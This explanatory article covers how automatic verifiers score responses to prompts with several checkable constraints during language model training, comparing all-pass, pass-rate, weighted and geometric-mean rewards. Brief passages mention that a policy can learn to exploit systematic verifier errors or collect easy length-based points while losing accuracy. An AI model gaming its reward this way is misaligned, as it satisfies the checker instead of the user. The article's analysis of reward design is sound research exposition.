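# Rewarding partial constraint satisfaction with automatic verifiers in language model training

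## Requests with several checkable requirements

Many prompts given to a language model set explicit requirements for the response beyond its topic, such as its length, format or the words it must contain. For example, a prompt might ask for a product description of at most 120 words that mentions the product's name twice and has exactly three bullet points. Each of these requirements is called a constraint, and a checker can test each one separately. Developers can train a model to meet constraints by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses, an automatic check scores them, and an update to the model makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A response can meet some constraints and miss others, so developers have to decide how much to reward partial success.

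Prompts with several requirements are common. For *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected about 57,600 prompts that programmers had written into software on the code-sharing site GitHub. To describe these prompts, they had to break each one into a sequence of instructions, which they sorted into 42 kinds. Missing one requirement can cause a software failure because another program often reads the reply. If the prompt asks for pure JSON (a machine-readable data format) and the model adds a friendly opening line, the next program may crash. In *MDP-GRPO*, Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) give legal and product templates as further cases, and remark that a mostly correct response with one violated constraint is often unusable. This is the main argument for giving no credit for partial success. The main counterargument is that a model that rarely meets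 every requirement has little to learn from such a reward.

### From one answer to a list of verdicts

Mathematics is the simplest case of automatic checking. A problem has one final answer, and the checker compares the model's answer with a reference. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a checker that normalises the notation, then uses the algebra library SymPy to test whether the two answers agree. It returns 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, even if the model's working was good.

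A prompt with constraints has no reference answer, since countless different product descriptions would satisfy it. Here the checker runs one test per constraint. A few lines of code can count words, and a few more can count bullet points. For a constraint on meaning or style, such as a friendly tone, developers usually ask a second language model to judge. In both cases the thing that does the testing is a verifier, and it returns 1 if the response meets its constraint and 0 if it does not. For a prompt $x$ with $K$ constraints and a response $y$, the results form a list, the verdict vector:

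$$\mathbf{c}(x,y) = (c_1, c_2, \dots, c_K), \qquad c_k \in \{0,1\}.$$

The maths check is the special case $K=1$. With four constraints there are sixteen possible vectors, and only one of them is complete success. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* that the vector records both whether a response succeeds completely and which requirements it meets. Most training algorithms need a single number per response, though, and reducing the vector to one number loses some of that information.

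### IFEval and its two scores

Researchers first used such checks to test models, and the best-known test is IFEval. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built it, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, because human rating was slow and expensive, and rating by a model was only as reliable as that model. IFEval uses only what they called verifiable instructions, which a simple deterministic program can check. Its 25 templates cover requirements such as word and sentence counts, required and forbidden keywords, the number of bullet points, upper or lower case, JSON output and a ban on commas. Most have slots for values, so one template can produce both "at most 100 words" and "at most 300 words".

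Zhou and colleagues appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to each base request. Randomly chosen constraints can contradict each other, for instance by asking for five paragraphs in under 20 words, so they used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations. They then had a model rephrase the remaining prompts for variety, and checked and edited the results by hand. This left 541 prompts.

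IFEval reports two scores (each in a strict version and in a looser one that forgives stray formatting). Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts whose response meets every constraint. Constraint-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints that the responses meet. If prompt $i$ out of $N$ has $K_i$ constraints with verdicts $c_{i,k}$, then

$$\text{prompt-level} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{k=1}^{K_i} c_{i,k}, \qquad \text{constraint-level} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{k} c_{i,k}}{\sum_{i} K_i}.$$

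The product in the first formula is 1 only if all the verdicts are 1. On the strict version, GPT-4 met 83.57% of the constraints in 2023 but met all the constraints for only 76.89% of prompts. For PaLM 2 Small, a Google model of the time, the two figures were 55.76% and 43.07%.

Papers differ in how they average the fraction of constraints met, so comparing their scores takes a little care. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues compute the fraction within each prompt and then average over prompts, whereas IFEval pools all constraints. If a model meets the only constraint of one prompt and none of the three constraints of another, pooling gives 25% and averaging by prompt gives 50%. The two methods agree when every prompt has the same number of constraints.

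The gap between full and partial success grows with the number of constraints. Yamashita and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model, before training it themselves, on prompts with one to five constraints. It met every constraint in 56.1% of prompts with one constraint, 29.9% with two, 18.5% with three, 7.4% with four and 3.7% with five. Most of this decline is expected from multiplying probabilities. If the model met each constraint with probability 0.561, independently of the others, the rates for two to five constraints would be about 31%, 18%, 10% and 6%. The measured rates are close to these for two and three constraints but lower for four and five. Constraints that interfere with each other would produce such a shortfall, but so could a different mix of constraints in the longer prompts.

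IFEval no longer separates good models from mediocre ones. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 many models scored above 80% on it, some with only 2 billion parameters. The paper introduces a replacement, IFBench, with constraints that models had not seen. However, IFEval's templates are still used in training data, and its two scores are still in use.

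### From a test to a reward

A program that can grade a test can also grade practice. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, took this step and gave the method its name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The usual way to train chat models by reinforcement learning relied on a reward model, a second network that had learned to imitate human preferences. RLVR puts a verification function in its place:

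$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the check succeeds,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 10$, a value they chose after pilot runs and did not tune. Training maximises the average of $v$ minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Lambert and colleagues used 29,946 prompts. About half were school and competition mathematics, and the other half, 14,973, combined ordinary instructions with constraints from the IFEval templates. A correct sum and a satisfied constraint thus earned the same reward.

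The first gains from training on constraints were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 81.1 to 82.4 on IFEval, and the 70-billion-parameter model from 82.6 to 83.2. Some of the smaller model's runs reached 84.8, but Lambert and colleagues did not choose them because they tended to do worse on other tests. Pyatkin and colleagues later started from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint and reached 92.2. They put several constraints into each training prompt, but they also added 29 new constraint types and changed the training algorithm, so the number of constraints alone does not explain the gain.

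Once a training prompt holds several constraints, "the check succeeds" needs a definition. A formula that turns a verdict vector into one reward is an aggregation rule, and two such rules serve as the reference points for all the others. The all-pass reward multiplies the verdicts:

$$r_{\text{all}}(x,y) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} c_k .$$

It is 1 if the response meets every constraint and 0 in every other case. The pass-rate reward takes their average, that is, the fraction of constraints met:

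$$r_{\text{rate}}(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k .$$

The two formulas mirror the two ways of scoring a test. Averaged over many responses to one prompt, the all-pass reward is the probability of meeting all the constraints together, which is what prompt-level accuracy measures. The average pass-rate reward is the mean of the separate probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{all}}] = P(c_1 = \dots = c_K = 1), \qquad \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{rate}}] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(c_k = 1).$$

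Suppose a prompt has two constraints. One model always meets exactly one of them, while another meets both half the time and neither the other half. Both models have an average pass-rate reward of 0.5, but only the second ever produces a fully compliant response. The all-pass reward averages 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. However, it doesn't distinguish a model that always misses exactly one constraint from a model that always misses all of them, because both average 0.

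Developers currently use both the all-pass and the pass-rate reward. *Olmo 3* applies the all-pass reward to prompts with up to five constraints. So does *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe with 14,000 synthetic single-turn prompts with constraints that Python programs can check. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. Part of its training uses prompts with an average of about 22 requirements, which a language model judges, and the response earns 1 only if every required one passes. A model that independently met each of 22 requirements with 95% probability would earn that reward about a third of the time. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues instead use the pass-rate reward to train small models on prompts with one to six constraints, and *VISA* (2026) uses it for instructions about images.

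### How the reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning, the model is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response and can generate samples from that distribution. Training shifts these probabilities. Lambert and colleagues used an older training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most work on constraints now uses in some form. GRPO takes less computation because it compares each response with others to the same prompt instead of using a second network for the estimate.

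1. Sample a response group, that is, $G$ responses to the same prompt. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64; groups of 8 or 16 are common in work on constraints.
2. Score each response, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. In *DeepSeekMath* a trained reward model supplied the scores. In RLVR the verifiers and the aggregation rule supply them.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each score.
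4. Divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean. The result is the response's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

5. Change the policy so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so, by an amount that grows with the size of the advantage.

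Suppose the policy answers a maths problem four times and gets it right twice. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of $+1$ and each wrong one $-1$. The algorithm applies a response's advantage to every token (word piece) in it, so a correct response's clumsy sentences gain probability along with its good ones. Two safeguards keep a single update from going too far. One removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio to its old value, and the other penalises distance from a reference copy of the model. *Olmo 3* uses a variant that drops both the penalty and the division in step 4.

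GRPO uses one reward per response, not the verifiers' separate verdicts on each constraint, and only the differences between rewards in a group affect the advantages. A response that meets half its constraints can therefore gain or lose probability, depending on the other responses in its group.

### A running example

One prompt and four responses will serve for the rest of the discussion. The prompt asks the model to explain composting to a new gardener, under four constraints:

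- (a) the response has at most 120 words;
- (b) it uses the keyword "compost" twice;
- (c) it has exactly three bullet points;
- (d) every sentence starts with a different letter.

Short programs can check all four constraints. The first three are routine for current models. Constraint (d) is harder, because the writer has to keep track of every earlier sentence opening while writing sensibly about compost.

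The policy produces a group of four responses. Response A is within the length limit and has the keyword "compost" and the three bullet points, but two of its sentences start with the same letter. Response B is within the length limit and uses the keyword twice, but it has the wrong number of bullet points and repeats opening letters. Response C starts every sentence with a different letter, but it exceeds the length limit, has no bullet points and uses the keyword only once. Response D is within the length limit and has three bullet points, but it fails the keyword and opening-letter requirements.

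| Response | (a) length | (b) keyword | (c) bullets | (d) letters | All-pass reward | Pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Every response fails at least one constraint, so the all-pass reward is 0 for all four, even though A fails only one constraint and C fails three. The pass-rate reward ranks A first at 3/4. B and D tie at 2/4, although they meet different constraints. C comes last at 1/4, although it is the only response that meets constraint (d).

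## How a checker decides whether one constraint holds

A code-checked constraint begins as a template with blanks. *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses templates such as "Answer in {} words or less" for a dataset of about 30,000 prompts. A program fills the blank with a number, such as 120, adds the finished sentence to the prompt, and saves the template's name and the number for the checker. context_bench's *IFEvalChecker*, which runs the IFEval checks, takes this record as two lists, one of identifiers such as `punctuation:no_comma` and one of the values for each identifier. Neither list contains the constraint's wording, so if a later rewrite of the prompt changes "at most 120 words" to "about 120 words", the checker still applies the old limit.

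Once the policy has produced a response, the check itself takes four steps:

1. Find the function that belongs to the identifier and pass it the saved values.
2. Cut the response down to the part that counts. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the checker should ignore it.
3. Split the remaining text into the units that the constraint is about, such as words or sentences.
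4. Count the units, compare the count with the saved values, and return 1 or 0.

For the word limit and the keyword in the composting prompt, the functions could look like this:

```
at_most_words(response, limit):
    text  = final_answer(response)
    words = split(text, at spaces and line breaks)
    return 1 if count(words) <= limit, else 0

keyword_count(response, keyword, n):
    text = lowercase(final_answer(response))
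    hits = count(whole-word matches of lowercase(keyword) in text)
    return 1 if hits == n, else 0
```

### Where simple code goes wrong

Most errors arise in step 3. Consider the bullet point `- **Well-rotted** compost doesn't smell.`, where the asterisks mark bold type. A person would count four words. The first function counts five, because a space separates the dash from the text. A version that counts unbroken runs of letters ignores the dash and the asterisks, but it counts six because it splits "Well-rotted" and "doesn't" in two. Whether a response close to the limit passes depends on which method is used. Code blocks cause larger errors. If a prompt asks for a short script with an explanation of at most 120 words, the function above counts the script too.

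The keyword function has similar problems. In "Composting turns scraps into compost", it counts "compost" once, whereas a plain search for the letters finds it twice. It also requires exactly two mentions. A user who asked for the keyword "twice" might be happy with three, in which case the test should be `>=`.

Sentences are harder to separate than words. A program that splits the text after every full stop will cut "e.g. leaves" in the middle. Bullet points often have no full stop, so the program may join three of them into one sentence. If it splits at line breaks instead, it may treat the dash as each bullet point's first character. Constraint (d), which requires a different opening letter for every sentence, would then fail for any response with three bullet points.

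*ScopeIF* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses one shared function for counting words and another for splitting sentences, unless a constraint specifies something else. This makes the verdicts consistent, but it doesn't ensure that they match what a user had in mind. Some wordings don't even specify the acceptable range. One *RECAST* template asks for about a given number of words, "plus or minus 20%", while others for the same kind of check ask only for "around" that number. The checker needs a tolerance in both cases, but only the first wording includes it in the prompt the policy sees.

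### Strict and loose checking

IFEval's strict checking runs the function on the unedited response. For loose checking, Zhou and colleagues also run it on copies with the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed. The response passes if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. If a response must begin with the word "Compost" but has a line such as "Sure, here is your guide" before it, the response fails the strict check and passes the loose one.

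Loose checking lets some real violations through. A 125-word response with a six-word opening line passes a 120-word limit, because 119 words remain without that line. The difference between strict and loose scores also varies a lot between models. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, measured a prompt-level accuracy of 79.9% for GPT-4o under strict checking and 84.8% under loose checking. For Crab-7B-DPO, an open model trained to follow complex instructions, the figures were 47.3% and 57.1%. Loose scores help diagnose such a model by showing how many of its failures come from markup and opening or closing remarks. Loose checking is riskier as a reward, because it would accept a JSON reply that a friendly opening line has made unusable.

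### Code, judges and hybrids

For constraints on meaning or style, the verifier is usually a judge, a language model that reads the prompt, the constraint and the response. A judge can handle constraints worded in any way, but it may miscount. Hybrid verifiers use both judges and code, and the simplest send each constraint to whichever suits it.

Peng and colleagues first compared code and the reasoning model QwQ-32B as verifiers on pairs of responses, where the verifier had to pick the one that followed the prompt better. When the worse response broke only length, format or keyword constraints, code picked correctly in 60.6% of cases and QwQ-32B in 31.5%. When it broke only style or content constraints, code was correct in 13.2% of cases and QwQ-32B in 48.1%. Sending each constraint to the better-suited verifier gave 58.1% accuracy overall, against 48.6% for code alone and 37.4% for QwQ-32B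 alone. Several of these figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing, presumably because a verifier can give both responses the same score and ties count as errors.

VerIF uses code to check constraints on length, format and keywords, and uses QwQ-32B as a judge for everything else. A language model wrote the code in advance, and Peng and colleagues found almost no errors when they reviewed it by hand. The training set has about 22,000 prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and roughly 78% of the constraints go to the judge. To save time, the judge reads all of its constraints for a prompt at once and returns a single verdict on whether the response meets all of them. The code also returns one verdict. The reward is the average of the two, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

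Peng and colleagues then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with parts of the verifier removed or replaced. The table shows the share of IFEval prompts the model fully satisfied and its scores on two other tests of instruction following. Multi-IF tests conversations with several turns, and CFBench tests a broad range of constraints.

| Verifier used in training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
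|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Code and QwQ-32B (VerIF) | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| QwQ-32B for every constraint | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
| QwQ-32B for judged constraints, the rest unchecked | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Code for code-checked constraints, the rest unchecked | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Code and Qwen2.5-72B | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Giving all the constraints to the judge lowers scores by two or three points on each test. Leaving constraints unchecked mostly lowers them more, although that comparison changes both which constraints the reward covers and what checks them. When code was the only checker, the model scored lower on CFBench than before training. The choice of judge also affects scores. Qwen2.5-72B is more than twice the size of QwQ-32B but doesn't reason at length before answering, and the model trained with it as the judge scored 7.6 points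 lower on IFEval than the one trained with QwQ-32B. Peng and colleagues suspect that judging many constraints in one pass requires step-by-step reasoning.

Guo and colleagues divide the work in a similar way but give each constraint its own verdict of 1 or 0. Rule-based validators test nine kinds of constraint, including length, keywords and the first or last word. Model-based validators test ten others, such as tone, role-playing and factuality. In a sample of constraints that the model had marked as violated during the construction of the dataset, human experts agreed with 90.1% of the verdicts. This figure does not measure how many violations the model misses.

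A judge is also slow. In VerIF's training, QwQ-32B ran on eight GPUs and still took up about 80% of each training step. In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) replaced the judge with a small classifier trained without human labels. They add constraints to a prompt one at a time and generate a response at each stage. If the new constraint is a friendly tone, the response written after adding it becomes a positive example for that constraint, and the one written just before becomes a negative example. These are pseudo-labels, because nobody has read the responses. Some will be wrong, since the earlier response may be friendly by chance and the later one may not be. The classifier learns from these pairs to estimate the probability that a response meets a given constraint. That probability is the reward for a judged constraint, while code still checks the others.

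The pseudo-labels were fairly clean, and a classifier trained on human labels did not do significantly better. For prompts with five constraints, the classifier took 0.3 seconds and QwQ-32B took 37.1. The classifier's rankings of responses were less like people's, with a rank correlation of 0.61 against 0.75 for QwQ-32B (1 would be an identical order). The trained policies scored 71.7% and 72.5% on IFEval, a smaller gap than the correlations suggest, though the classifier's policy trailed by four points on CFBench. When Ren and colleagues dropped the code and used the classifier to score every constraint, IFEval accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Together with Peng and colleagues' result for the judge, this is good evidence for keeping code wherever a short program can check the constraint.

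### Testing verifiers against people

Language models used as judges agree with people less than their fluent explanations suggest. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared model and expert verdicts on whether responses met each item on a list of requirements. Llama 4 Maverick, prompted as a judge, reached an F1 score of 0.515 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Fine-tuning on expert judgments raised the score to 0.656, and reinforcement learning that rewarded matching the experts' verdicts then raised it to 0.728. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.723 without such training.

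Wen and colleagues tested a closer combination of judge and code. Their constraints often apply to part of a response, as in a request for ten titles of eight words each. A fixed program can easily count the words but may not find the titles, because one response puts them in a numbered list and another in bold. In their method, tool-grounded verification, the judge reads the response, then writes a Python function for it and copies out the passages the function should examine. An interpreter runs the function, and the judge uses the result to report a measured value and a permitted range for each title. The constraint holds if every value lies within its range. The judge may overrule an obviously wrong result.

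To test this method, Wen and colleagues took 500 prompts with two responses each. Two annotators judged every constraint and a third person settled disagreements, which gave 5,350 human verdicts, 1,843 of them violations. A verifier that passed everything would therefore be right 66% of the time. They report the verifier's accuracy on single constraints and how often it agrees with the annotators on which response in a pair meets more constraints, with ties counted as a separate result.

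| Verifier | Accuracy, GPT-OSS-120B | Pairwise agreement, GPT-OSS-120B | Accuracy, Qwen3-32B | Pairwise agreement, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.923 | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.606 |
| Rules (code written by the model) | 0.860 | 0.738 | 0.799 | 0.668 |
| Judge that writes its own tools | 0.935 | 0.842 | 0.881 | 0.734 |

GPT-OSS-120B does better alone than the rules do, which seems to contradict Peng and colleagues, but the constraints here are more complicated than a word limit and the judge is a newer model. The rules also differ from IFEval's hand-written functions, since the same model writes them for each case. Much of the benefit of the tools comes from fitting them to the response. When GPT-OSS-120B had to write its tool without seeing the response, accuracy was 0.922, no better than without tools. The method takes a lot of compute, and in training, 24 of the 32 GPUs only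 ran the judge.

Pairwise agreement is lower than accuracy because each comparison of two responses depends on about 10.7 verdicts on average, and one error can turn a tie into a win. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 0.935 would mean that all the verdicts for a pair were right only about half the time. Agreement is still 0.842 because some errors cancel out and others are too small to change the order.

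For training, pairwise agreement is more informative than accuracy on single constraints. Because GRPO compares rewards within a group, an error that lowers every response's reward equally does no harm, but one that reverses the order of two responses pushes the policy towards the worse one. The two measures can rank verifiers differently. With Qwen3-32B, the judge alone is more accurate than the rules on single constraints but agrees with people on fewer pairs. This may be because code tends to make the same mistake on both responses, while a judge's mistakes are less consistent.

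### How errors add up

The damage from wrong verdicts also depends on the aggregation rule. Take a response that meets all five of a prompt's constraints, and suppose the verifier wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, independently. The response earns the all-pass reward only if all five verdicts are right, which has probability

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.774 .$$

It therefore loses the reward about 23% of the time, while its expected pass-rate reward falls only to 0.95.

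These averages make the pass-rate reward look safer than it is. Suppose the verifier also overlooks a violation 5% of the time, and we compare the perfect response with one that violates exactly one of the five constraints. Under the pass-rate reward, the perfect response scores higher about 78% of the time, ties 19% and scores lower 3%. Under the all-pass reward, the figures are about 74%, 25% and 1%. The pass-rate reward therefore gets the order wrong more often, although it produces fewer ties. He et al. suggest that errors on individual requirements may be one reason their model learned less from a pass-rate reward than from an all-pass reward. The comparison would look different for two imperfect responses, because the all-pass reward can hardly distinguish between them even with a flawless verifier.

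Guo and colleagues argue that averaging over more than ten constraints dilutes a verifier's occasional mistakes. This holds for independent mistakes, but many are systematic. For example, a word counter that counts bullet-point dashes as words overcounts every response that has them. Over thousands of updates, this error would steadily favour responses with fewer bullet points, and a policy can also learn to exploit such errors.

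### Constraints that contradict each other

Even with a perfect verifier, no response can satisfy every constraint in a prompt if the constraints contradict each other. For example, a JSON object with two entries needs a comma, so a prompt that asks for one and also bans commas is impossible to satisfy fully. The all-pass reward is then 0 for every response, and the policy learns nothing from the group. The pass-rate reward still varies, but it is highest for responses that break only one of the two constraints, regardless of which.

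Developers can keep prompts with conflicting constraints out of training with a conflict list, a table of templates that must not appear together. The program that builds the prompts checks the list before it adds another constraint. IFEval's public code includes such a list. But a list of pairs can't catch every conflict. Some conflicts, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, depend on the values filled into the templates. Others arise only when three constraints are combined. For example, a response of at most 120 words can have at least ten sentences or at least 15 words in every sentence, but not both, because ten sentences of 15 words take 150 words.

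Other projects use different safeguards. Ren and colleagues fix the kinds of constraint in advance, to avoid obvious conflicts, and let the model that writes the prompts choose freely among them. Wen and colleagues have language models read the finished prompts and discard any with contradictory or impossible requirements. Guo and colleagues and Peng and colleagues start from an existing response and turn properties it already has, such as its length or style, into constraints. If the properties were extracted correctly, that response satisfies all the added constraints at once.

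All of these methods remove conflicts from the training prompts, but users will still write conflicting constraints. Such conflicts are common in complex prompts, according to *ConInstruct* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can detect and resolve them. A policy trained only on filtered prompts gets no practice in pointing out conflicts.

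## Combining the verdicts into one reward

The rule for aggregating the verifiers' verdicts determines how much each missed constraint lowers the reward. The all-pass and pass-rate rewards are the simplest rules. Developers have tried several others, mostly to give some constraints more weight or to keep a few easy successes from offsetting a serious failure.

### Sums, averages and weights

IF-RLVR, the training method that Pyatkin and colleagues developed alongside IFBench, uses a weighted sum. The reward for a response to a prompt with $K$ constraints is

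$$r_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k \, m_k \, w_k ,$$

where $c_k$ is the verdict, $m_k$ a multiplier and $w_k$ a weight. Only the product of $m_k$ and $w_k$ affects the reward, so together they act as a single weight. If all of them are 1, the reward is simply the number of constraints met. The training prompts had up to six constraints, so a perfect response would then earn anything from 1 to 6, depending on the prompt.

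An unnormalised sum gives a prompt with six constraints a larger reward range than a prompt with one, as if it mattered more. In standard GRPO this has little effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any factor that all responses to a prompt share. The larger range matters if the algorithm omits that division, as Olmo 3's does, or if the reward has another term of fixed size. In one variant, Pyatkin and colleagues add 1 point when a preference model also rates the response highly. With unit weights, that bonus equals the maximum constraint reward on a one-constraint prompt, but only a sixth of it on a six-constraint prompt.

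Dividing the unweighted sum by $K$ gives the pass-rate reward, which has the same range for every prompt, so a perfect response always earns 1. *VISA* uses this reward, as do Guo and colleagues in RLVC, their reinforcement learning method for the RECAST data. Each satisfied constraint adds only $1/K$ to the reward. This is 0.25 for the composting prompt, about 0.075 for a RECAST prompt with the average 13.4 constraints, and about 0.03 or less for the RECAST prompts with more than 30.

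A plain average also contains hidden weights. Of the 13.4 constraints in an average RECAST prompt, 8.6 are judged and 4.8 are code-checked, so the judge controls nearly two thirds of the reward. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ImpRIF*, write this choice into their formula. For conversations with several turns, they compute one pass rate over $n$ code-checked constraints and another over $m$ judged items, then combine them in proportion to their number:

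$$r = \frac{n \, r_{\text{code}} + m \, r_{\text{judge}}}{n+m} .$$

VerIF instead gives the code and the judge equal shares, because Peng and colleagues average one all-pass verdict from each:

$$r_{\text{VerIF}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\prod_{k \in \text{code}} c_k + \prod_{k \in \text{judge}} c_k\right).$$

An average prompt in their data has only one or two code-checked constraints, and these determine half the reward. Within each half, partial success earns nothing. Suppose the composting prompt also asked for a friendly tone, and all four responses met that request. Each response fails at least one code-checked constraint, so all four would earn 0.5, although their pass rates range from 2/5 to 4/5. Peng and colleagues mention multiplying the two scores instead of averaging them, which would turn their rule into the all-pass reward.

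Explicit weights determine how much each constraint counts relative to the others. Suppose a developer gives constraint (d), the different opening letters, a weight of 3 and the other three constraints a weight of 1 each, then divides the weighted sum by 6. Response A, which meets everything except (d), and response C, which meets only (d), both score 3/6. With any higher weight on (d), C would score higher than A. Users rarely say how many formatting rules they would give up for one keyword, so the developer has to guess the weights or derive them from something measurable, such as how rarely the policy meets each constraint.

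The exchange rate can also change with the score. Yang and colleagues have a stronger model answer the same prompt, and they add a bonus equal to the amount by which the policy's score exceeds that model's score:

$$r + \max(0,\; r - r^{*}),$$

where $r^{*}$ is the stronger model's score. Below $r^{*}$, each constraint has its ordinary value. Above it, each further constraint counts twice.

### Products, minimums and geometric means

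Under any of these averages, a response can make up for one failed constraint by meeting others. The all-pass reward rules this out by multiplying the verdicts. Two other formulas seem to offer a milder version of the same idea, the minimum and the geometric mean:

$$\min_k c_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left(\prod_{k=1}^{K} c_k\right)^{1/K} .$$

With yes-or-no verdicts, however, the geometric mean (the $K$-th root of the product) and the minimum are both identical to the all-pass reward. Like the product, they equal 1 if every verdict is 1 and 0 if any verdict is 0.

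The formulas differ only if a failed constraint can score above 0, either because the scores are continuous or because the developer replaces 0 with a small floor. With a floor of 0.1, response A has the scores 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, and its geometric mean is

$$(1 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 \cdot 0.1)^{1/4} = 0.1^{0.25} \approx 0.56 .$$

The table applies the same floor to the other responses and to one that meets every constraint. The pass rate has no floor.

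| Response | Constraints met | Pass rate | Product | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All constraints met | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 3 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| B and D | 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| C | 1 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The minimum still gives the four imperfect responses the same reward. For a pass rate $p$ and a floor $\varepsilon$, the geometric mean equals $\varepsilon^{1-p}$, so it ranks the responses exactly as the pass rate does but spaces them differently. Going from three satisfied constraints to four adds 0.25 to the pass rate but 0.44 to the geometric mean. Going from none to one also adds 0.25 to the pass rate, but only 0.08 to the geometric mean. When the floor is near 0, the geometric mean behaves like the all-pass reward. As the floor approaches 1, the rewards move closer together and the steps between them become almost equal,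 as they are in the pass-rate reward.

Geometric means are more natural for continuous scores. *C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to modify candidate drug molecules. Each prompt specifies some properties to improve and others to keep close to their current values. An S-shaped (sigmoid) function converts each property to a score between 0 and 1. For a property that has to improve, the score is 0.5 at the target value. The reward is the geometric mean of the scores.

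This is meant to stop the policy from sacrificing one property for another. Suppose two properties conflict, and the policy can reach the score pairs (0.9, 0.1), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9). The arithmetic mean is 0.5 for the two lopsided pairs and 0.4 for the balanced one, so it favours sacrificing a property. The geometric mean is 0.3 for the lopsided pairs and 0.4 for the balanced one. Its slope shows why. For a score $s_j$,

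$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial s_j} = \frac{r}{K s_j},$$

so a small improvement is worth most on the lowest score.

Gao and colleagues compared the two means on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, 33.7% of its molecules met the benchmark's success criterion, which requires improving the targeted properties while keeping the others stable. Training with the arithmetic mean lowered this to 24.2%, while the geometric mean raised it to 39.7%, or 48.9% with the sigmoid added. They did not try the sigmoid with the arithmetic mean. Without the sigmoid, a property measured on a wide numerical scale can dominate an average, which may explain part of the arithmetic mean's poor result. Yes-or-no verdicts already share a scale, so the experiment is weak evidence against the pass-rate reward.

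In a variant that normalises each property separately, Gao and colleagues had to replace the geometric mean, because normalised scores can be negative. They used a smooth approximation to the minimum, which has the general form

$$-\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{k} e^{-\beta s_k} .$$

The lowest score dominates more as $\beta$ increases. Unlike the exact minimum, this formula gives partial credit even for yes-or-no verdicts. With $\beta = 5$, response A scores about 0, B and D score −0.14, and C scores −0.22. A perfect response scores 0.72.

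### Essential constraints as a gate

A prompt can combine requirements that a response must meet to be usable with others that only improve it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula for each kind to train SearchLLM, which writes answers to searches on the social platform RedNote. The essential criteria cover factual grounding, basic answer quality and format, including length. The others include putting the main answer first and avoiding repetition. Wu and colleagues rejected a plain weighted sum because a policy could earn easy points, for example from length-based scores, while its answers became less factually accurate.

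In their rule, the essential scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ form a factor $B$, and the other scores $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$ form a weighted average $U$, with weights that experts choose:

$$B = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + \delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1/m}, \qquad U = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j s'_j}{\sum_{j} w_j}, \qquad r = B \cdot U .$$

$B$ is a geometric mean with a floor. If the response does well on every essential criterion, $B$ is close to 1 and the reward is close to $U$. Failing one of them lowers $B$, which reduces the reward for everything else. The small constant $\delta$ is there because Wu and colleagues compute $B$ from logarithms. Without it, a score of 0 would require the logarithm of 0, and the slope of $\log B$ would grow without limit as a score approached 0. Including $\delta$ caps the slope at $1/(m\delta)$.

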